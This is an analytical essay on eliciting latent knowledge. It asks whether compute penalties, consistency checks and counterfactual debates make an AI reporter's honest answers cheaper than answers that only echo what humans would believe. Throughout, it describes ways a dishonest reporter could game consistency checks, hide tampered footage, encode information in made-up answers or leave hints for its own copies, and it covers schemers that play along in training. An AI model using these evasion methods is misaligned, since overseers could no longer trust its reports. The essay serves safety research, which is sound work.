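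The human simulator may also be able to reuse the predictor's computation. A good predictor probably models people, because people appear in the footage and react to what they see. If it has already computed what a guard at the screen will believe, the human simulator can look that up. Christiano and colleagues consider this sharing almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They set it aside because preventing it would not stop a reporter from modelling people by itself. It matters more for a compute penalty, since sharing could remove much of the computation that the simulator would be penalised for. Sharing would probably help most with ordinary human beliefs, because the predictor has little need to compute what an extremely thorough observer would find if no such observer is in the scene.

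The gap may widen again if AI assistants help the people the human simulator has to imitate. Christiano and colleagues limit this help to what a developer could feasibly provide on top of training the predictor, so a bigger predictor allows more assistance, which gives the simulator more to compute. The Alignment Research Center concedes that this stronger human simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to favour it, or might even answer every question correctly. But it says a new argument would be needed to show this, and to show that the extra complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

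The reply about AI assistance seems stronger for running time than for description length. Harder scenes and longer deliberation can keep adding to the time a simulator needs. But the best theory people could ever reach by doing science may have a fixed length, and assistants that share the predictor's parameters add little to the description. A running-time penalty may therefore still favour the direct translator when a complexity penalty no longer does.

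Christiano and colleagues would also accept a weaker result, in which direct translation is useful to the fastest reporter even if that reporter is not always honest. Such a reporter might contain a direct translator together with some shortcuts that occasionally produce false answers. They hope that people with AI help could learn the translator and the shortcuts separately, then discard the shortcuts when they want a true answer. They put the chance of improving their penalties enough to get reporters of this kind at below 50%.

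### Charging for the late stages of the predictor

Another way to increase the human simulator's penalty, suggested by Christiano and colleagues, is to let the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read and penalise it for all the computation that went into them. The predictor works out where the robber and the diamond are on the way to its final result, the predicted footage. The direct translator needs only the earlier results, while the human simulator needs the footage.

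On its own, this penalty would encourage a reporter to read only the predictor's inputs and recompute the rest itself, so the penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. The running-time penalty does both when the reporter is given only the predictor's random numbers, because later results take more computation to rebuild.

In a case that favours the honest reporter, a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 10, and the picture rips in minute 90. Suppose the predictor works through the scene in order. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has reached minute 10. The human simulator has to follow the scene to the end, because what people believe depends on whether they ever see a clue.

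A more careful robber reverses this. He first hacks the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and he takes the diamond only if he is sure that nobody can find out. Suppose he hacks the camera in minute 5 and decides in minute 10. By minute 5 it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe isn't settled until minute 10. The human simulator can stop at minute 5 and answer "yes", while the direct translator has to keep reading until minute 10.

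The general problem is that a reporter under this penalty gains by stopping as early as it can. An honest reporter can answer "yes" only once it finds a good argument that the diamond will stay. A dishonest one can also stop if it finds a good argument that people will *believe* it stays. If looking for this extra argument takes little compute compared with reading further, the dishonest reporter is faster on average, even if the shortcut helps in only a few training scenes. It will then use the same shortcut in scenes where someone has successfully hacked the camera.

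The Alignment Research Center received several variations on this idea in its contest. Some entrants proposed penalising the number of variables a reporter reads. This fails for almost the same reason, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than determining what is true. Others wanted to restrict the reporter to a small fixed set of variables, but a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of claims has no fixed place for the fact about the diamond. Another proposal was to give many reporters different random selections of the variables, in the hope that some selections would allow only direct translation. But if human simulation needs far fewer variables, nearly every selection that is sufficient for translation will also be sufficient for simulation.

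### How large a translator can get

The counterexamples based on a growing predictor raise the question of whether the translator's complexity has any limit, which researchers have disputed on online forums. One side argues that the predictor sets a limit. If "knowledge" means information that the predictor uses to improve its forecasts, then a reporter would at worst have to repeat the predictor's work and add a part that depends only on the human model. On this view, the translator might always have, say, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, so it would grow without limit as predictors grow but never be arbitrarily larger than the predictor.

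The other side replies that this covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor may have one variable for the diamond's position and others for the walls of the vault. Working out whether the diamond is inside the vault then takes a further calculation, and people can ask endless questions that need longer calculations. The proposed definition of knowledge also seems too narrow, because it can exclude events that a reporter should reveal. Once a screen covers the camera, events behind it may make no difference to the footage, so the predictor would not count as knowing about them.

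The sceptics seem right that no limit holds for every question a person could ask. This may not matter much for the vault, whose owner needs answers to only a short list of questions. One can break each question on a fixed list into simpler ones until the predictor contains the answers. The total work of combining those answers then gives a limit, though perhaps a very high one.

But neither side's answer settles whether honesty takes less compute, because a compute penalty compares the translator with the human simulator. A translator that takes 0.1% of 10<sup>13</sup> steps still takes 10<sup>10</sup>, ten times as many as the simulator in the earlier example. With a limit relative to the predictor, anyone who can run the predictor can also run the honest reporter, but the honest reporter may still take more compute than the simulator.

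The contest results do not settle the question either. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and rejected several with counterexamples that assume the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. For instance, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what really happens, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Others proposed penalising any reporter that someone could easily convert into a model of human behaviour, but a human simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its own workings. Another proposal was to hide parts of the footage at random, and the counterexample is a simulator that gives the best answer it can under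 uncertainty.

All of these proposals increase the computation the human simulator needs, but the counterexamples assume it needs so little to begin with that it still needs less than the honest reporter. The Center's method allows this assumption, because a single coherent case is enough to defeat a proposal. The contest treated the assumption as already established, and the entries about varying answers received honourable mentions rather than prizes. But since the counterexamples all start from this assumption, the rejected proposals are not separate evidence for it. If it is false for real systems, some of these proposals might work.

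One prize-winning proposal starts with a predictor simple enough that direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions. Developers could then improve the predictor in small steps and penalise only the *changes* to the reporter, so that updating an honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center worries that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of representing the world, as if a model of the Game of Life that tracked cells began to track moving objects too. An honest reporter would have to learn to translate the whole new representation at once, even if that representation contributed little to the forecasts at first. Adding a human simulator for that part could then be easier. The reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge, depending on how the predictor represents it.

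Real predictors may also be easier to translate than their size suggests. As a deliberately crude example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works on a tidy Bayes net with up to 10<sup>9</sup> parameters might work on a realistic, messy AI with up to 10<sup>12</sup>, because most of the AI's parameters would not describe one unified model of the world. In practice, they would train many reporters under different mixes of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. The honest reporter would then need the lowest total penalty under only one of the mixes. This precaution works only if nothing in training rewards reporters for raising false alarms.

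### The cost of a hidden aim

A separate argument is that schemers, or deceptively aligned models, have to plan as well as do their work. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to work out why it should do well in training and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its work, it has to hide that too. He imagines a model that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence and spends ten of them deciding to play along, which is about 0.1% of its computation. A schemer might save something by having a simpler goal, but he estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs this saving, although he calls the calculation hazy and says that both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as how much scratchpad a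 model gets. The extra computation would be even smaller if the model remembered its decision or made it in parallel with other work. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a later forum post, gives a 75% probability that a mild length penalty would fail to remove scheming from a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero if the model already schemed when training began. It argues that this kind of training leaves a lot of slack and explores alternatives poorly, so a few wasted steps would make little difference.

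## What consistency checks add to the cost of a false answer

If nobody compares its answers, the human simulator can treat each scene separately and give whatever answer a person would find most convincing. A consistency check that compares the answers across many scenes may reveal contradictions, even if each answer looks fine on its own.

The simplest check compares answers about nearly identical scenes. In one proposal from the Alignment Research Center's contest, a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the real one. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the footage. The direct translator reports all ten thefts, but the human simulator reports the first nine and then answers that the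 diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the scene has changed.

"Almost nothing" is hard to define. Training could compare scenes in which the predictor's internal state is nearly the same, but if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state even though it describes a very different world. There may also be no suitable pair of scenes. When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it asked entrants to allow for undetectable tampering that has nothing recognisable in common with any tampering people can detect. A check that works in that case has to look for patterns across many scenes.

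### Why a false account might be expensive to maintain

If training picks the scenes at random, a reporter has to answer a question about one scene without information about which other scenes its answer must fit. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe about a billion different scenes, which make roughly 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs. A reporter that makes up its answers may have to consider many of them before it replies. The direct translator doesn't have to consider any, because all its answers come from the predictor's single model of the world. Its answers are as consistent as that model, and the check adds nothing to its running time. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that "just answer honestly" could become the way to pass that takes the least compute.

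They compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions a powerful prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using polynomial space (memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem), so the verifier can't rely on it for any claim that takes more memory than that to check. Lying is much harder for two provers who can't communicate. Neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they need one story that works for every combination of questions, and in general they can't find one even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy on a much wider range of problems. However, the result only limits what liars can get away with, and doesn't show that honest provers have little to compute.

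The human simulator also gets a lot of consistency without extra computation, because it uses one human theory of the world and people's beliefs are reasonably coherent. If people think objects usually stay where they are, the simulator will rarely report a diamond that jumps about, because it searches for explanations of the footage that people would find normal. A check can catch it only by finding places where the human theory and the predicted footage disagree.

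### Two explanations for the same picture

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over the actions the vault might take, there is a 1% chance that it stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of scenes.

Some of these actions have an innocuous-looking feature, X. For instance, the vault's computer may read one location in memory over and over, which can corrupt nearby memory and be the first step towards hacking the camera. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't know what it does, so they still give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each. When X is present, the predictor accounts for its effect and gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, so it predicts footage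 of a safe diamond about 50% of the time.

The human simulator gets that 50% from the predicted footage and uses the human theory to explain it. Whenever the diamond looks safe, a person would conclude that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors, and would think these equally likely. So the simulator assigns 25% to each.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
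|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for "both" in the human simulator's column. That seems to be the share among scenes where the diamond looks safe. Their method gives 0.25% over all scenes with X. Both figures are far below 6%.

The human simulator makes tampering and defence seem to occur together less often than chance would predict, because either one is enough to explain the footage and a person who accepts one no longer needs the other. To account for a diamond that looks safe 25 times as often as people expect, the simulator multiplies the probability of each explanation by 25, from 1% to 25%, and the probability of both together by 25, from 0.01% to 0.25%. But if both really were 25 times as common and still independent, they would occur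 together 625 times as often, or about 6% of the time.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *p* be how often people expect the diamond to look safe given X, and *q* how often it does in the predictor's footage. If people think the two explanations are independent, then in the human simulator's answers

chance of both ÷ chance of both under independence = *p* / *q*.

Here the ratio is 2% / 50%, or 1/25. If people expect the diamond to look safe more often than it does, the ratio is above 1 and the correlation is positive. Suppose they give tampering and defence a 50% chance each, so they expect the diamond to look safe 75% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time. The simulator then gives 33% for each and 17% for both together, where independence would give 11%. If *p* equals *q*, there is no correlation. So this check only works on features that people are wrong about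 in a way that changes how often they expect the footage to look good.

Applying the check means running the predictor on many scenes and asking the reporter four yes-or-no questions about each one: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. Counting how often each of the 16 possible combinations of answers occurs shows how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. A person compares this with what they expected to determine whether a human simulator would produce a negative or a positive correlation, and correlations in that direction are penalised in training.

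A fairly small sample of scenes with X is enough to detect the inconsistency. In 1,000 such scenes, the human simulator reports both events two or three times, whereas it would report both about 60 times if the events were independent. But if only one sequence of actions in 1,000 produces X, collecting those scenes at random takes a million runs of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the tests adversarially, by searching for ones that a given reporter is likely to fail. The developer does this computation during training, and it doesn't count towards either reporter's running time.

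The honest reporter can fail the check too, so Christiano and colleagues go too far when they claim in a footnote that the human simulator will always show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator. Suppose the vault has the resources to tamper or to defend but not to do both, and does each 25% of the time. The direct translator truthfully reports a 0% chance of both happening together, while the human simulator reports 0.25%, so the honest answers look slightly worse. Real correlations should differ from people's expectations in both directions, and these differences should roughly cancel out over many features, whereas the simulator's correlations go in the penalised direction each time. The check is therefore more reliable when totalled over many features than on any single one. Even a total could mislead if one strong real correlation dominated it, or if someone in the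 scenes had a reason to produce such correlations.

### Learning to look consistent

A reporter trained against these checks can pass them without being honest. Christiano and colleagues describe it as playing a "look consistent game", and ask whether it can cheat at this game and, if so, whether cheating is fast.

They suspect that some way to cheat the checks always exists. If it didn't, the checks alone would establish the truth, but people usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before.

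In the vault example, a false answer can pass a consistency check. Suppose the check requires that tampering and successful defence be independent, and that together they account for the diamond looking safe half the time. The true rates, 49% for tampering and 1% for defence, pass. So does a reporter that gives 29% for each and 8% for both, although it reports a successful defence 29 times as often as one happens. A person who initially thought tampering and defence equally likely might prefer the false version.

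Some facts have so few connections to others that a reporter can make up answers about them freely. The Alignment Research Center found this problem in proposals to reward reporters whose answers help another AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could use made-up answers as a code to pass information to that AI. Consistency checks stop the reporter from inventing each answer separately, which the Center thought could greatly increase the computation the reporter needs. But what happens on the dark side of the moon has no bearing on the vault, so the reporter could encode anything in its answers about the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem for scenes where tampering is plausible, because the footage then leaves many things open, including whether there was any tampering.

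Christiano and colleagues sketch a cheating procedure that starts from the human simulator's answers. The reporter looks for features like X where those answers would show a telltale correlation, and works out whether it would be positive or negative. It then shifts its answers in the opposite direction, without contradicting the predicted footage. It does this for enough features that its consistency penalty falls by more than it loses by giving less human-like answers.

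A reporter that does this can go further than the check requires. In the vault example, it might report 30% for each event and 10% for both, which is a slightly positive correlation, when the check tests for a negative one. It would then look more consistent than the honest reporter. Ideally a check would give the honest reporter the best possible score, but that is difficult when people have systematically wrong beliefs. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to consistency checks. They also haven't specified the cheating procedure precisely enough to confirm that it gets a low loss.

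A very capable reporter might also try to avoid the game by leaving hints for copies of itself that are answering questions about other scenes. A commenter raised this under the contest announcement, and one of the report's authors replied that it was an important kind of counterexample that the report had not really addressed. He suggested, among other things, training the reporter on the probability it assigns to answers that match those of its copies, rather than on its score in the game. He also suggested running the reporter on encrypted data, which might be practical if encryption added only about 1,000% overhead.

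Most of the cheating procedure uses only the human theory, so it takes the same amount of work however big the predictor is. The exception is working out the direction of each correlation. The reporter has to know whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely given X, and the obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on several other scenes with X. A running-time penalty counts these extra runs. If the reporter needs ten of them, it does at least ten times the predictor's full computation, while the direct translator reads through the predictor's results at most once. Without a shortcut, the check would make cheating take much more computation than honesty, even if the human simulator took far less before.

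### A model of intermediate size

As a shortcut, Christiano and colleagues propose using an intermediate model that is better than the human theory but far smaller than the predictor. If this model's estimate of how often the diamond looks safe given X differs from people's estimate, people are probably wrong, and the reporter gets the required direction without running the predictor.

In their example, the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup> × *N*. Suppose a run of the intermediate model uses 2*N* units of compute and the direct translator uses compute for every part of the predictor it reads. The table shows how many runs of the intermediate model would use as much compute as one honest answer.

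| Share of the predictor that the direct translator reads | Cost of the honest answer | Runs of the intermediate model at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10<sup>12</sup> × *N* | 500 billion |
| 1% | 10<sup>10</sup> × *N* | 5 billion |
| One part in a million | 10<sup>6</sup> × *N* | 500,000 |
| One part in a billion | 1,000 × *N* | 500 |

A cheating reporter that corrects 100 correlations, with 1,000 runs for each, needs about 200,000 × *N* computation. If plain human simulation needs *N*, the check multiplies the dishonest side's computation by about 200,000 and leaves the honest side's unchanged. But if the direct translator reads 1% of the predictor, the cheating reporter needs only 1/50,000 as much computation as the translator. If the direct translator can answer from one billionth of the predictor, it needs only 1/200 as much computation as the cheating reporter.

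The table assumes that the compute for a run is proportional to the model's size, but inference often takes more than that. If the compute grew with the square of the size, and *N* was a million, the cheating reporter could do only 250,000 runs with the compute needed to read the whole predictor. The reporter might also need fewer runs than the table allows for, because training could store the direction of common correlations in its parameters.

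The effect of a consistency check depends largely on how many of the suspicious correlations an intermediate model would find. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, a critic pointed out that a model of size 2*N* may understand the memory trick but not some far stranger hack that only the predictor understands. On scenes with the stranger hack, that model makes the same mistake as people, so the reporter leaves the correlation in and fails the check. The direct translator passes the check on both kinds of scene, so a large enough consistency penalty should favour it.

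The reply was that the cheating reporter does only slightly worse on the checks and is fast enough to make up for it. On this view, a predictor of size 10<sup>12</sup> × *N* doesn't predict much better than a model of size 2*N*. The biggest correlations come from people's biggest mistakes, which a slightly better model would probably also notice, and a rough idea of the size of a mistake is enough to correct for most of it. The critic expected the smaller model to fix only a small fraction of the discrepancies.

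The critic's doubt seems reasonable, because the problem is about things that the predictor has learned but people don't understand, even with AI help. If tiny improvements on the human theory revealed most of them, people could presumably make those improvements too. But the reporter doesn't have to learn how the stranger hack works. It only has to learn that the diamond looks safe surprisingly often when that feature is present, which a small model could do with enough footage.

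Making the consistency penalty heavier helps only up to a point. Because people are wrong about some correlations, a false reporter can sometimes look more consistent than the direct translator. A very heavy penalty would then favour the false reporter, even if it needed an intermediate model almost as large as the predictor. A proposal to rank reporters by consistency first and use speed only to break ties has the same weakness.

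When the intermediate model fully captures a scene, it already contains the information about whether there was tampering. Reporting that information would be faster than giving a false answer and running the model thousands of times to disguise it. A reporter under time pressure might therefore answer easy questions truthfully from the intermediate model and use direct translation for the hard ones, which would be an acceptable result. But it would need a fast way to tell which scenes the intermediate model captures. If it misjudged a scene with a hack that only the predictor captures, it would give the same false answer as before.

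Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check gives direct translation a large computational advantage. According to the contest announcement, a penalty on behaviour alone would most plausibly surprise the Center by making cheating computationally difficult, for example with consistency checks.

Nobody on either side had a general way to design such checks. Christiano and colleagues would start with conditional probabilities that people are confident about, such as the chance that a block is in a certain place given that it was there a moment ago. The checks have to tolerate ordinary human mistakes without becoming trivial to pass, and it isn't clear which scenes to average over. Even if Christiano and colleagues had a simple check on which the honest reporter was perfectly consistent, they would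 not know how to turn it into a working training method.

### Consistency training for language models

Researchers have since begun to train language models for consistency. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues argue that many failures are hard or impossible to detect by checking one response at a time, because they appear only across responses to different inputs. Their examples include models that adapt too much to individual users and models that draw some logical conclusions but miss others. The researchers propose optimising directly for self-consistency.

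In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to respond similarly to related inputs. The results varied significantly across 108 open-source models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to misbehave in a controlled way. Such training could entrench a false answer because a model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question is perfectly consistent, and these methods mostly work without labels that would mark the answer as false. The correlation check is more specific, because it penalises a pattern that comes from explaining the predictor's footage with a human theory.

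These experiments test how consistency training changes a model's behaviour, whereas Premise 3 is about how much longer a model has to reason to keep a false account consistent as the number of comparisons grows. One could measure this by rewarding some models for false answers and others for true ones, applying the same checks to both, and recording how many tokens each needs to pass. The test scenes would have to be new to the models so that none could repeat a rehearsed account.

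## When the added cost outweighs a size advantage

Questioning can greatly increase the computation that false answers require, but they may still require less than true ones. Avinash Kori and Sammy Martin give an example in "Counterfactual Debates for ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge), a proposal that combines a debate between reporters with a penalty on computation time.

The numbers in the example are illustrative, because the proposal reports no experiments and there is no sign that anyone has built the system. The proposal is undated, but it cites Christiano and colleagues, so it can't be older than December 2021. Kori's nearest later work, *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), uses exchanges of arguments for a different purpose. STAI CDT's *Q&A* (2025), an interview by the doctoral training centre where Kori studied, covers his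 thesis and recent papers but no version of the proposal.

### A debate between causal models

Several reporters look at the same predictor and argue about why it made a certain prediction. Each reporter contains a structural causal model, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, rules for calculating each variable from its causes, and random noise for whatever the rules leave out. All the reporters receive the same graph, but each learns its own rules.

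A causal model can answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the vault's computer has repeatedly read one memory location, and the camera shows a diamond. To answer what the camera would have shown without the repeated reading, the reporter infers what happened in the actual scene, changes that one variable and recomputes everything that depends on it. If the reading led to a hacked camera and the robber would have taken the diamond anyway, the direct translator answers "an empty pedestal". A human simulator that infers the vault fought off the robber answers "a diamond".

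In each argument, a reporter has to explain how much some feature inside the predictor matters to the prediction. The arguments produce a revised version of the predictor's internal state, which records how important each reporter says each feature is. This revised state yields a new forecast. A judge, either a person or a fixed set of rules, compares the new forecast with the original one and with what happened, then gives the reporters rewards that add up to zero.

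The comparison with what really happened is a weak point. If "what really happened" means the later footage, a hacked camera fools the judge too. If it means the true state of the vault, the judge needs to know what the reporters are there to report, and people know that only in easy scenes.

Kori and Martin expect human simulators to need more computation than direct translators. Before it first answers, a simulator has to choose a false account that will survive objections, while a direct translator can simply answer. The other reporters can also search a simulator's answers for suspicious correlations. The simulator might disguise some of these, but other simulators would probably disguise theirs differently, so their accounts would conflict. Direct translators all read the same predictor and should agree quickly. Kori and Martin therefore predict that simulators will take longer to agree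 in a debate, and they suggest penalising computation time so that the delay lowers their score.

Another proposal is to let reporters read only the predictor's later layers, which are expected to contain abstract knowledge about the diamond. This could stop a simulator from looking up the predictor's forecast of what a guard would believe. But a basic human simulator needs only the predicted footage, which also comes at the end of the predictor's computation, so the restriction could easily favour that simulator over an honest reporter.

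### The break-even point

In Kori and Martin's example of failure, answering counterfactual questions, dealing with objections, and agreeing on a false prediction with all the other simulators each multiply the human simulator's computation by 10, for a total factor of 1,000. But if the simulator starts out 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller than the direct translator, it still uses 10<sup>17</sup> times less computation.

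To find the general condition, let *T*<sub>D</sub> and *T*<sub>S</sub> be the running times of the direct translator and the human simulator before any questioning, and let *k*<sub>D</sub> and *k*<sub>S</sub> be the factors by which questioning multiplies them. If the two reporters do equally well otherwise, the penalty favours the direct translator when *k*<sub>D</sub>*T*<sub>D</sub> < *k*<sub>S</sub>*T*<sub>S</sub>, which is the same as

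*k*<sub>S</sub> / *k*<sub>D</sub> > *T*<sub>D</sub> / *T*<sub>S</sub>.

In the example, the left-hand side of the condition is 1,000 and the right-hand side, the cost ratio, is 10<sup>20</sup>. The condition does not include λ, the weight of the penalty, so raising λ can't help the honest reporter here.

The table shows how many separate overheads it takes to pass the break-even point if they all multiply and fall only on the simulator.

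| Cost ratio | Overheads of 10 needed | Overheads of 2 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 7 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 7 | 20 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 | 40 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 21 | 67 |

A ratio of 10<sup>20</sup> is extreme. If the simulator takes 10<sup>9</sup> steps, an honest answer takes 10<sup>29</sup>, which would take about 3,000 years on a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second. Kori and Martin also measure the simulator's initial advantage in size but the overheads in computation time. A translator that used only a billionth of itself for each answer would reduce the ratio of computation times to 10<sup>11</sup>.

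But much smaller ratios are enough to outweigh an overhead of 1,000. In Christiano and colleagues' example for consistency checks, the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human model. If the direct translator reads 1% of that predictor and the simulator runs the human model once, the translator uses 10<sup>10</sup> times as much compute as the simulator. After Kori and Martin's three overheads are added to the simulator, the translator still uses 10 million times as much.

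Honesty remains expensive even past the break-even point. With a cost ratio of 10<sup>10</sup> and an overhead of 10<sup>11</sup>, training would favour the direct translator, but the developer would still pay for 10<sup>10</sup> times the computation of an unquestioned simulator. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* notes that low costs could be crucial if AI companies believe they are in a race. A developer who believes this might drop the questioning.

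### Costs that multiply and costs that add

Three overheads of 10 multiply to 1,000 only if the tasks are nested. If the simulator considers ten false stories, tests each story against ten counterfactual questions, and tests each answer against ten possible objections, it runs its human model 1,000 times. But it may be able to choose a story in ten runs, answer the counterfactual questions in ten more, and deal with the objections in another ten, for a total of 31 runs including the original one.

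If an honest answer takes as much computation as 100 runs of the human model, the direct translator is ten times cheaper when the simulator's costs multiply, but about three times more expensive when they add. If an honest answer takes 20 runs, it is cheaper in both cases, and if it takes 10<sup>20</sup>, it is more expensive in both. For costs that add, with *A*<sub>D</sub> and *A*<sub>S</sub> as the extra work for each side, the condition becomes

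*A*<sub>S</sub> − *A*<sub>D</sub> > *T*<sub>D</sub> − *T*<sub>S</sub>.

The outcome probably depends mainly on whether the extra work grows with the predictor. If the simulator has to rerun the whole predictor even once to keep its answers consistent, that alone can close a gap of 10<sup>20</sup>, whereas 1,000 runs of a small human model hardly affect it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the human model is mostly enough to keep the answers consistent.

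A direct translator's objections might force a simulator to consult the predictor, because they can draw on facts that only the predictor has worked out. The simulator would also have to find those facts to prepare for every such objection. But in Kori and Martin's design, each reporter receives the other reporters' arguments as input, so a simulator can wait for an objection and then look for a reply that a person would find convincing. This takes some runs of the human model for each objection actually raised.

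Letting the reporters read each other's arguments also removes the isolation that makes lying so hard for two provers who can't communicate, and that could force liars to do much more computation. If the work of lying doubled with each extra yes-or-no question, 67 questions would be enough to overcome a ratio of 10<sup>20</sup>. The reporters avoid this extra work because they can adjust their stories as they go. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a weak verifier can learn the truth about a wider range of problems from two cooperating provers who can't communicate than from two competing ones. Making the reporters compete therefore doesn't make up for letting them see each other's arguments.

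### What the honest reporter has to add

Kori and Martin's example assigns all the overhead to the simulator, which amounts to setting *k*<sub>D</sub> at 1. That seems to understate the direct translator's overhead. The direct translator's advantage comes from looking up what the predictor has already computed about the actual scene, but the predictor may never have computed what would have happened if the robber had stayed at home.

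If ten counterfactual questions each require as much reading as the original question, they also multiply the honest reporter's computation by about 10, and the ratio of overheads falls from 1,000 to 100. If each question instead requires a new run of the predictor, and the honest reporter originally read only a millionth of the predictor's computation, ten questions could multiply the reporter's computation by around 10 million. The simulator would only need to rerun its model of the human on an imaginary scene.

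There are two ways around this. The developer could run the predictor on the altered scenes and leave that computation out of the penalty, as in the basic version of the running-time penalty. Or the translator could answer from its own causal model, if that model already contains the predictor's information. Kori and Martin seem to intend the second, but a causal model that good might take a lot of compute to run.

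The condition also applies when the honest reporter needs less computation at the start. Suppose the direct translator needs 200 steps and the simulator needs 1,000, a ratio of 0.2. The penalty favours honesty without any questioning, and it continues to do so unless questioning increases the translator's steps by a factor more than five times as large as the simulator's. For instance, questioning might double the simulator's work to 2,000 steps and multiply the translator's by 12, to 2,400. The simulator would then need fewer steps, and the developer would have done better to ask nothing. Debates like the one about counting primes, where refuting a lie takes far more work than telling it, show that such a reversal is possible.

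Counterfactual questions may also be easier for a simulator to fake than Kori and Martin expect. The Alignment Research Center considered a related contest entry in which the developer changes the predictor's state just enough to make the reporter give a different answer, recomputes whatever depends on the change, and checks whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. In the Center's counterexample, the reporter uses one part of the predictor as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for the counterfactual and simulates a person answering questions about it. The reporter passes the test because altering the signal is the smallest change that produces the requested answer, and so is the change the developer makes.

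This trick would not apply directly to a debate in which people ask counterfactual questions in words. There the simulator has the even simpler option of imitating people, who constantly reason about what might have happened.

### When every simulator tells the same story

In Kori and Martin's other case of failure, which doesn't depend on the cost ratio, all the simulators independently learn nearly the same human model, so they have no disagreements for the debate to expose. The debate then adds nothing beyond a single reporter, and if one simulator can cheat the consistency checks, a group of identical simulators can too.

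This seems quite likely, because all the simulators learn from the same labels. Kori and Martin expect direct translators to agree because they share a predictor, but human simulators also imitate the same people. Giving every reporter the same causal graph makes them even more alike, since only the rules attached to the graph can differ.

In a scene where the vault may have either fended off the robber or hacked the camera, two simulators could match all the training labels and still give the two explanations different probabilities. A long enough debate can reveal even small differences. A set of 100 random questions has a 63% chance of revealing a disagreement if the simulators disagree on 1% of possible questions, but only about a 1% chance if they disagree on one in 10,000.

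A disagreement between two simulators doesn't show what is true. The judge still has to interpret it, and may reward the simulator whose account sounds more plausible. That will tend to be the one that matches the judge's own beliefs more closely, so training may gradually remove the differences that the debate depends on.

Similar difficulties arise if a developer trains many reporters and keeps those that agree. The Alignment Research Center objects that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that producing even one would solve most of the problem. It adds that if training is biased towards particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to strengthen that bias.

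The effect of selecting for agreement depends heavily on how much human simulators vary. Suppose each training run has a 90% chance of producing a human simulator and a 10% chance of producing a direct translator, and the developer keeps only groups of ten that agree completely. If all simulators give the same answers, a group that agrees is about 3.5 billion times as likely to consist of simulators as of translators. If simulators come in 100 equally common varieties that contradict each other, such a group is about 290 million times as likely to consist of translators as of simulators. Translators become more likely than simulators once there are 12 varieties.

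Diversity could be very powerful, but only if it makes each kind of simulator rare, and having many kinds doesn't guarantee that. In an online discussion of the contest, one commenter suggested that there are exponentially many ways to change how a simulator behaves on unfamiliar scenes, and that each is likelier than direct translation. If so, agreement would still select a simulator.

### Opposed rewards and agreement

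Kori and Martin rely partly on opposed rewards to keep the reporters different. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, offers some support for the idea that assigned positions produce different arguments. Language models often trust their first answers too much, so the paper's method assigns them positions in advance, which makes a model justify an answer it might not have chosen. This doesn't necessarily give the model a different picture of the world, since two copies of one human simulator could argue opposite sides from the same human theory.

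Opposed rewards might help more when the footage hides a theft. A reporter that has to argue that the diamond is gone gets little help from a human theory that assumes the footage is accurate. The predictor has the evidence, so this reporter has a reason to learn to translate it, if it can make the judge understand what it finds. This is hard in the cases that matter most, where people can't follow how the tampering works.

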